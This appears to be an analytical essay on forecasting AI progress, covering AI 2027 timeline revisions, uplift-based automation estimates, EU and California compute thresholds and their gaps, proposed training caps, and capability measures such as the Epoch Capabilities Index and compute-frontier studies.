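Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project relied heavily on the time horizon, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The project's timelines lengthened over 2025, and in December it published a new model with later dates.

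AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. That figure is an average over categories such as compute, revenue and benchmark scores. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error. *Uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up research, was one of the weakest categories, mainly because the project had since lowered its estimate of what uplift was at the start of 2025. The 65% therefore reflects an overestimated starting point as well as slower progress.

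At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which pushed those dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, and in August it moved them slightly earlier again. The August update added two ways of estimating when AI will automate coding, because nobody knows what time horizon that would require and forecasters disagree about how the time-horizon trend will curve. One is based on developers' revenue and the other, which the project prefers, is based on coding uplift.

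In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that full automation would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in about May 2028. His median in February had been 2029.

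The starting value for uplift is the forecast's weakest input. A METR study estimated uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. A starting value of 1.2 moves the forecast date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to about September 2027. By August the project had also raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027.

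### Which updates came from the prescription?

Forecasters disagreed about whether the new prescription meant longer or shorter timelines. Ord argued for longer ones because RL requires so much compute. *METR Time Horizons* argued for short ones because growth had been faster since 2024, and gave a median of three years to human-level AI. But it raised the same concern as Ord and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of compute.

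The AI Futures Project's later forecast changes are harder to explain. It lowered its estimate of early uplift because of evidence about how people work with AI, including a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. That evidence is about how useful models are, regardless of the mix of compute used to build them. The uplift and revenue methods also reflect any gains from RL but can't separate them from other improvements.

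The largest recent shift came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Mowshowitz writes that the assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines. The comparison period already includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain the doubling, although further scaling of RL could explain part of it. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

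Some observers had little reason to change their views. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long doubted that test scores carry over to open-ended work, was not surprised that models did badly on METR's new judgment tasks. As of November 2026, the slowdown that Ord and others expected had not appeared on checkable tasks. Better RL methods, cheaper inference and the use of AI in research could each have delayed it, but the published data don't show how much each contributed.

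## Testing compute thresholds against a changed prescription

Lawmakers also use training compute to identify the most dangerous AI models, ideally before release, when nobody has been able to test them. The European Union and California set *compute thresholds*, which place extra duties on a developer that trains a model with more than a set number of FLOPs. The reasoning is that more compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more harm. But how capable a model a given amount of compute produces depends on the prescription, so a threshold chosen under one prescription may cover different models under the next.

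### The thresholds and what they count

The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

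The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the law allows for both errors. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does match them.

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP marks out general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties such as documentation. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also explain what developers should include in their totals:

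| Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters, in pretraining or later | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Writing private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs this one learned from |
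| Other computation before release that makes the model more capable | Training reward models, and experiments that only taught the researchers something |

California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same number for a reporting requirement, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

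Both laws therefore count RL compute. The EU also treats all versions a developer builds on one pretraining run as the same model, so a model can be released below the threshold and cross it later as the developer adds more RL.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how much can depend on these details. Its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula with active parameters, 3% below the EU threshold. If its RL took the same share of compute as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, 3.75% of pretraining, the total would be just above. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an honest developer could report a figure on either side. (Using total parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above even California's threshold, but the Commission recommends the 6ND formula only for dense models.)

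### One threshold, three ways to split the compute

A dense model with N parameters, trained on r tokens per parameter, takes 6rN² FLOP to train, so the largest model that fits under a threshold of C FLOP has √(C/(6r)) parameters. The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, with losses from Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla formula. The last column gives the compute a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss.

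| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Compute-optimal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44, as in PaLM | 1.07 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 1.92 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 20 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.91 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 200 | 91 billion | 18 trillion | 1.92 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Suppose lawmakers had set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2022 with models like PaLM in mind. After the Chinchilla correction, developers could reach the same loss with 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute-optimal models between those two figures would then fall below the threshold, although each would be at least as good as the models the law was meant to cover. The EU's actual threshold dates from 2023, so it already reflects Chinchilla, but another similar correction would have the same effect.

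Overtraining has the opposite effect on a threshold that lawmakers chose with compute-optimal models in mind. The 91-billion-parameter model exceeds the threshold, but a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below it. If only capability matters, flagging the overtrained model is a false alarm. But it costs about a third as much to run as the 289-billion-parameter model, so more people can afford to use it, and anyone with a fixed budget can run about three times as many attempts. A regulator worried about widespread misuse might therefore want the threshold to cover it.

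These shifts are fairly small, a factor of 1.7 in either direction. A threshold based on parameters would have done much worse, since the three models differ almost twelvefold in size.

Distortions are larger at the lower threshold, where developers overtrain far more. An annex to the Commission's guidelines lists a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and so exceeds the threshold for general-purpose models. Another model in the annex, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP and falls below the threshold. Epoch's refit gives the larger model a clearly lower loss, 2.10 against 2.27, and the real gap is probably wider because such formulas overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. The Commission says that exceptions are possible on both sides of the threshold, so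 it could still treat the larger model as general-purpose.

The 10²³ FLOP threshold also depends on a scaling prescription. The AI Act describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The Commission converted that description into FLOP by looking at how much compute developers typically use to train models of about that size. Training a billion-parameter model with 10²³ FLOP takes almost 17 trillion tokens, more than 800 times the Chinchilla ratio. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model could have up to 29 billion parameters before it reached the threshold.

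The Commission first suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the threshold within months because it decided that several of its original examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits, were unrepresentative.

### Capability from outside the count

Longer reasoning is a bigger problem for compute thresholds than a new split between parameters and tokens. It can greatly raise a model's scores, but the compute it uses doesn't count as training compute. The RL that teaches a model to reason at length does count, but at first it was a tiny share of the total.

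If the new methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance about ninefold, as in Epoch's illustration for GPT-5, a model that used to need 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below the law's threshold. This reduction applies only to tasks where reasoning helps, but those include programming, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called *distillation*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, would use about 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, or 1% of its pretraining compute. If the text stays private, the small model's developer has to count the compute used to generate it, but not the compute used to train the large model.

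Another gap concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly and concedes that few modifications now meet the threshold. But RL can change a model significantly with far less compute. If an outside company had given DeepSeek's base model the RL that produced R1-Zero, it would have used about a ninth of the compute needed to trigger the rule.

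The law's main remedy for all of these cases is designation, though someone has to notice the model first. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in designating it, and neither depends on training compute.

### Should the number go up or down?

The answer depends on what lawmakers mean by a dangerous model. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the Commission says the level isn't fixed because those models keep improving. California's law covers particular harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these harms, including contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries and giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model that can do such things remains just as dangerous after a more capable one is released.

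These two aims require opposite changes to a threshold. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the EU's 2023 threshold would have to rise 64- to 125-fold in three years, to around 10²⁷ FLOP, to keep pace with the frontier. The largest runs grew more slowly than that for part of the period. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the threshold would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over the same three years to keep catching the level of capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. A 1.7-billion-parameter model in the Commission's annex used that much, and nobody thinks it is as capable as the best models of 2023. An absolute threshold low enough to catch the most efficient models would therefore also catch many harmless ones.

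Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also support revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

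### The case for an imperfect filter

Critics doubt that revising the threshold can fix the problem. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for thresholds to work well. Toby Ord has argued that scaling up test-time compute weakens rules based on training compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites distillation and efficiency gains as further problems for such rules, and warns that the EU's detailed safety code could matter little if the law doesn't classify models correctly.

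The usual defence of compute thresholds, which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler set out in 2024, is that compute should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Testing then determines what safeguards those models need. Compute suits this role because developers have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, when there is no model yet to test.

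Filtering models by training compute also saves the European Commission work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, too few to test every language model on the European market. The Commission estimates that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, so most small developers fall below the threshold.

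The defence is convincing for new splits between parameters and tokens, which change the effective threshold by less than a factor of two. It is weaker for reasoning and distillation, where the change can be around tenfold and the models missed may be the ones regulators most want to see. Missing a model is also more serious than a false alarm, because nobody has to evaluate the model unless the Commission steps in. A developer whose model is wrongly included has some extra work and can contest the classification, although its duties continue in the meantime. This favours a low threshold with an easy way to contest classification, as long as staff can handle the cases.

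The defence also assumes that officials will keep the number up to date, and the EU's record on this is poor so far. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review of the threshold a priority but had moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Those criteria matter most for models that the threshold misses. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, although tens of models were likely to pass the old one within months. The EU amended the Act in May, but to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

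The number of models a compute threshold covers depends on a political decision about where to set it, as well as on compute. Anyone forecasting that number should therefore make one forecast with the current threshold and another with a revised one.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals go further and would cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one, a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, which would set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which would make a fixed cap steadily less effective. They therefore also propose restricting research on algorithms, while admitting that this may be "controversial and normally a bad idea".

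How long a cap lasts depends heavily on that rate. The table shows how many years would pass before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until the cap allows today's 10²⁶-FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Core algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | 18 |
| 1.9-fold | Forethought's figure for progress at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.2 |
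| 3-fold | The draft agreement | 4.2 |
| 16-fold | MIRI's lower estimate | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher estimate | 1.1 |

Forethought argues that the threefold estimate is too high if compute is capped. The estimate comes from years when developers' compute was growing rapidly, and many of the important improvements depended on scale. Part of the measured progress therefore came from growth in compute, which a cap would stop.

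The Chinchilla correction, for example, would have been useless under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²³ FLOP, it would have given developers who had been following Kaplan's formula exactly a one-time sevenfold gain.

A cap might also slow the discovery of new methods. When a method's advantage grows with scale, large experiments show more clearly that it beats a well-tuned older one. Sanderson and colleagues similarly expect hardware restrictions to slow compute-dependent breakthroughs but not to stop other improvements. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the combined gain from the scale-independent improvements they tested at less than tenfold. Even another full tenfold gain would give a developer capped at 10²⁴ FLOP the equivalent of only 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of 10²⁶.

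The same reasoning counts against plans that allow more compute but try to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a proposal to let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. At that scale, even a poor implementation of a scale-dependent method would show a large advantage. Forethought compares this to a world where nobody had invented the transformer. A badly built transformer would beat the older LSTM design by perhaps 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which is still large enough for somebody to notice.

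The argument for caps could fail in several ways. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining loss, and nobody has measured how the gains from RL change with scale. Forethought thinks they probably grow with scale, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before RL can reinforce its successes, but calls the question deeply uncertain. Better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may be behind most software progress, could be a larger problem. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the data helps small runs more than large ones, and developers under a cap would keep all of that benefit.

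MIRI's much faster rates would make any fixed cap short-lived. They probably overstate underlying progress, and a discussion of MIRI's estimate gives some reasons, including that developers tune newer models to the tests and that test questions leak into the training data. Some of the remaining measured progress comes from reasoning and from learning from stronger models. A cap on training wouldn't limit how long a model reasons, and models trained before the cap could still serve as teachers.

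A cap may also fail to prevent discoveries, even if it limits their immediate value. A reader of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* noted that researchers first found the transformer, mixtures of experts and a memory-saving technique called multi-query attention in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The draft agreement would allow runs 100,000 times larger. Researchers could keep finding scale-dependent methods whose full benefit appears only above the cap. A developer who broke the agreement, or the first one to train a large model after it ended, would then get all of those gains at once.

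## Choosing a measure of progress that outlasts a prescription

Forecasters, like regulators who rely on compute, have to keep up with changing prescriptions. To find an alternative to compute, a forecaster can check how well each candidate trend continued in 2022, after the Chinchilla paper, and in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The trends in parameter and token counts did not continue in 2022. Test scores should be more reliable, but a single test stops being useful once the leading models get nearly everything right. Researchers get around this by combining many tests into one scale, or by studying how scores relate to compute across thousands of models.

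### One scale for many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places models and tests on the same scale with the equation

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and s is the test's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point.

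Most models have scores on only a few of the tests. The paper's 1,324 scores fill less than a fifth of the grid formed by its 179 models and 38 tests, so the method relies on models with scores on several tests to link those tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easier test, so its capability is 0, and model B scores 88%, so its capability is 2. B also scores 12% on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 4. Model C has a score only on the harder test, and it is 50%, so C's capability is 4. A and C are now on the same scale, even though they have no test in common.

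In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand either, so a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The paper sets them by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit doesn't use a model's size, training data, compute or release date, so a new prescription can affect the scale only by changing how well models do on the tests.

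### Estimating algorithmic progress from the scale

The paper then brings in training compute C by assuming that capability rises with its logarithm:

a = k ln C + b

The slope k is the return to extra compute, and the level b reflects the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share methods and data. The average k across three generations of Llama was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, the team could calculate b for any other model from its capability and compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A rise of Δb divides the compute needed for a given capability by e^(Δb/k), so the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

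The full range is from no improvement to a 50-fold gain a year, mostly because k is uncertain. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a 20-fold one, and the team could not explain the difference. The estimate also depends somewhat on the prescription. Within each family, Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta trained every model size on the same amount of text, so k mostly measures the return to adding parameters. k could differ for a family whose training data grew with model size.

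A better method might raise k instead of b. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at compute C₀, but the new one's k is 10% higher. To match a new-method model trained with compute C, the old method needs (C/C₀)^0.1 times as much compute. That factor is 1 at C₀, about 1.6 at 100 times C₀ and about 4 at a million times C₀. Chinchilla's gain over Kaplan's advice also grew with compute.

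Because the fit holds k constant, such a change would look like a steady rise in b, and the sixfold rate would be too high for a developer whose compute had stopped growing. The same problem arises in the dispute over Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time.

### The index in 2022 and 2024

Epoch keeps an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Models far above or below a test's difficulty all score near 100% or 0%, so their scores barely distinguish them.

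Epoch AI also extended the index back to December 2021, which makes it possible to look for an effect of Chinchilla. Gopher scores 104 points and Chinchilla, trained with about the same compute, scores 111. Epoch AI puts progress before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, so Chinchilla's 7-point gain equals roughly ten months of progress. But the uncertainty ranges, 82 to 110 and 90 to 116, overlap heavily. Chinchilla also never led the index, because GPT-3.5, which is dated two weeks earlier in the data, scores 119. The trend shows no clear break in 2022, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out.

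The trend did break in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning trend to June 2026 gives about 144 points, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. That error of about 18 points is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

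The Rosetta Stone paper's own test gave a milder result. A straight line through the leading models up to September 2024 only slightly underestimated the following year, but a year gives a change in slope little time to add up. The team also searched for the break automatically and found progress speeding up 1.95-fold in April 2024, five months before o1. The speedup was just below their twofold threshold for a detection. In simulated data with no acceleration, the search still reported one 38% of the time on average, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on such a detection alone.

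The index still worked as a measure after its trend broke, because it could rank reasoning models against older ones, which parameter counts could not do.

### What the index leaves out

The ECI has no term for price or speed. Epoch tests many reasoning models at high settings, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking, so a higher score can come from a better model or from more test-time compute. A forecaster interested in widespread use also needs to track the cost of reaching a given score.

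A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where images were taken. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models can score low even if they are very capable in their own field.

Developers can also train for particular tests. The Rosetta Stone paper compared tests whose results leading developers had published with tests whose results they had not, assuming that developers try harder on the tests they report. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. Leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. But training for a reported mathematics test probably also helps on an unreported one, and this comparison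 can't detect that.

A broader problem is that good test scores may not carry over to real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff. None of them met its standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

Even a finding that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay that compares the ECI to IQ, argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, so a ten-point gain in 2023 may not be the same amount of improvement as a ten-point gain in 2026. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, but even that can change as Epoch adds results. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in data through December 2025, but slightly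 behind it in the September 2026 data. A forecasting question about the ECI should specify which version of the data will settle it.

### The best scores at each level of compute

The ECI ignores compute, so it can't help a forecaster who knows a developer's budget and wants to predict a score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, addressed this with about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard. For each of six tests, they estimated how high a model can score after post-training, given the pretraining compute C of the model it is based on. Their curve is

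boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(u + v log₁₀ C)))

It rises with compute from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + H. The team fitted it so that 98% of models would score below it, because the very highest scores are often outliers. The fit uses a lopsided penalty, with each point by which a model exceeds the curve costing 0.98 and each point by which it falls short costing 0.02. Raising the curve a little lowers the total penalty as long as more than 2% of the models are above it, so the best fit leaves about 2% above. (The team rounded off the corner in this penalty to make the fit easier to compute.)

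At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set), and 42% on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). Using the top 2% also reduces the influence of the prescription, because a model with a poor split between parameters and tokens will usually fall below the boundary, where it has little effect on the fit.

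To see whether the boundary lasts, the team divided the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to the models from one period and counted how many models in the next stayed below it. On four tests (GPQA, BBH, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), the share below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and at first on IFEval, too many new models scored above it.

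Two percentage points is a loose standard. The target is for 98% of models to fall within the boundary, and no share can exceed 100%, so even a boundary that is far too high misses by only two points. A share of 96% also misses by two points, but it means that twice as many models as intended beat the boundary. Accounting for compute does improve the predictions. Across all six tests, the curve missed by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

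These checks looked only about three months ahead, so Zhang and colleagues also tested another 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still capped the best scores on most tests. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute. One would expect the 2024 change to appear in mathematics, since RL works best on problems with checkable answers. But the team used the leaderboard's standard procedure for every model, which may not have allowed reasoning models to generate as much reasoning as they usually do. As a result, the other boundaries could look more stable than they are.

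The team also estimated a boundary by model size. At 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest models. On MMLU-Pro, the boundary moved a lot against size but stayed fairly stable against compute. Overtraining probably explains part of the difference, because it puts more compute into a model of the same size.

The method's main gap is that it doesn't account for anything after pretraining. Two models built on the same base count as having the same compute, even if one had far more RL or thinks for much longer. As spending on RL and longer thinking grows, boundaries will rise for reasons the curve doesn't include. The method can still help detect these changes, because when clearly more than 2% of new models beat an old boundary, something other than pretraining compute has improved. Repeating the check doesn't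 require testing every model, since a well-chosen set recovered nearly the same boundaries at about 20% of the full cost.

### How much of the frontier is compute

Better scores can come from moving along such a curve, by using more compute, or from the curve itself rising. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with

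ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

The left side is the *log-odds* of the score, corrected for guessing. The last three terms cover progress shared by all developers, each developer's own methods, and a remainder specific to each model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2.

The best model of the first period was Llama 2 70B and the best of the last was GPT-4.5. The log-odds rose by 2.5 between them. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the developers 0.3, while the remaining term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute. The study's headline figure is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. That figure comes from breaking down each top model's score separately, which gives 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. If we instead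 break down the improvement from one model to the other, compute explains more than all of it. The percentage depends on which breakdown is used, but compute is the largest factor in both.

The same study found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. The smallest amount of compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

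These results are compatible because they measure different things. At the frontier, compute grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 powers of ten, while a 7.5-fold saving is 0.9 powers of ten, so compute makes up four-fifths of the total. The 15% comparison holds the score fixed and uses the model that reached it with the least compute, so all of the improvement has to come from efficiency. Choosing that model also favours those with unusual advantages, such as learning from a larger model whose compute isn't counted. Across all 809 models, compute explains just 32% of the variation in scores.

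The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful because it relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Josh You's estimate of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 implies that such a run would have taken half the company's chips for a year. If the true figure was a tenth as large, compute would contribute 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed all estimates from that source.

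Shared progress was also uneven. Almost all of it came between the first period and the second, which ended in June 2024, and none came between the second and the third. A forecaster who converted the 7.5-fold gain into a yearly rate would therefore be extrapolating from a single jump.

The study's largest limitation is that it leaves out reasoning models, because the data don't include the compute they use while reasoning. With the ten excluded models added, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute was still the largest factor. Mertens and colleagues warn that frontier progress may slow considerably if compute growth slows. Their warning follows from how developers improved models up to early 2025, but it doesn't account for how much developers can gain from RL and longer reasoning.

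### Comparing the measures

No measure of capability has a trend that clearly held through both changes. The ECI is the best starting point for forecasting general capability, because it covers many tests and doesn't depend on how developers divide their compute. Forecasts based on it still need a wide range of estimates for its slope. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret but covers a narrower set of tasks.

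| Measure | Dependence on the prescription | Record in 2022 | Record in 2024 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Direct | Growth nearly stopped | Leading models shrank | Developers change it whenever a better split appears |
| Training tokens | Direct | Jumped from about 300 billion to over a trillion | Kept growing | Leaves out RL and reasoning |
| Training compute | Small for the total, large for what it yields | Held | Largest pretraining runs stopped growing for a while | Leaves out test-time compute |
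| Score on one test (MMLU) | Only through results | Beat the forecast by 10.5 points | Little room left after GPT-4's 86% in 2023 | Saturation and training for the test |
| METR's time horizon | Only through results | No clear break, but few models | Growth sped up | Few measured human times for long tasks |
| ECI | Only through results | No clear break, but very uncertain | Growth roughly doubled | Leaves out cost, and its steps may not be equal |
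| Zhang's boundary | Through pretraining compute | Not tested | Stable on four tests, rose in mathematics | Leaves out compute spent after pretraining |
| Mertens's breakdown | Through training compute | Data start in October 2022 | Leaves out reasoning models | Uncertain compute for closed models |

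## Putting future prescription changes into the forecast

Even a forecast of results rather than parameters can be wrong after the next prescription change, because the change can make results improve faster. Nobody can say what the next change will be, but past ones give some idea of how often they come and how much compute they save. Suppose a developer's largest training run in December 2026 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and a forecaster wants to know how good the developer's best model will be in December 2029.

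### Keeping the prescription separate

The forecast needs an outcome that isn't defined by parameters or tokens. This example uses growth in effective compute relative to 2026, because researchers have measured past prescription changes in the same terms. If someone else has to settle the question, a published score such as the ECI is better, because nobody can observe effective compute directly.

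If the plain trend continues, physical compute will grow 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Over three years, physical compute will grow 47-fold and efficiency 27-fold, so effective compute will grow about 1,260-fold.

The forecaster treats the prescription as a separate part of the forecast, consisting of a goal, some limits and a scaling law, and can replace any of these without changing the rest. Nardo did this in 2022, applying several prescriptions to the same compute projection. In one version, developers switched to Hoffmann's prescription in April 2022, so the typical model immediately shrank from about 51 billion parameters to 17 billion and then grew more slowly than before.

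The table does the same for the example, a dense model trained with 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2029. The last column gives the compute that a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss, according to Epoch's refit.

| Goal and limits | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute-optimal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss, 20 tokens per parameter | 6.3 trillion | 125 trillion | 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
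| Cheap to run, 400 tokens per parameter | 1.4 trillion | 560 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cheap to run, with only 300 trillion tokens of text | 2.6 trillion | 300 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Lowest loss, with half the compute kept for RL | 4.4 trillion | 89 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, before any gain from RL |

Parameters differ by a factor of 4.5 and tokens by a factor of six, but the equivalent compute differs by a factor of only 2.5, which is less than five months of growth in effective compute. The scaling law is the least reliable entry because this budget is about a million times larger than those in Hoffmann's experiments.

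### How often prescriptions change

The scaling prescription changed four times from the start of 2018 to the end of 2026, or 0.44 times a year. The changes were Kaplan's prescription, Hoffmann's, the move to overtraining, and the move to reasoning models. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). With λ = 0.44, the chance of none in three years is 26%.

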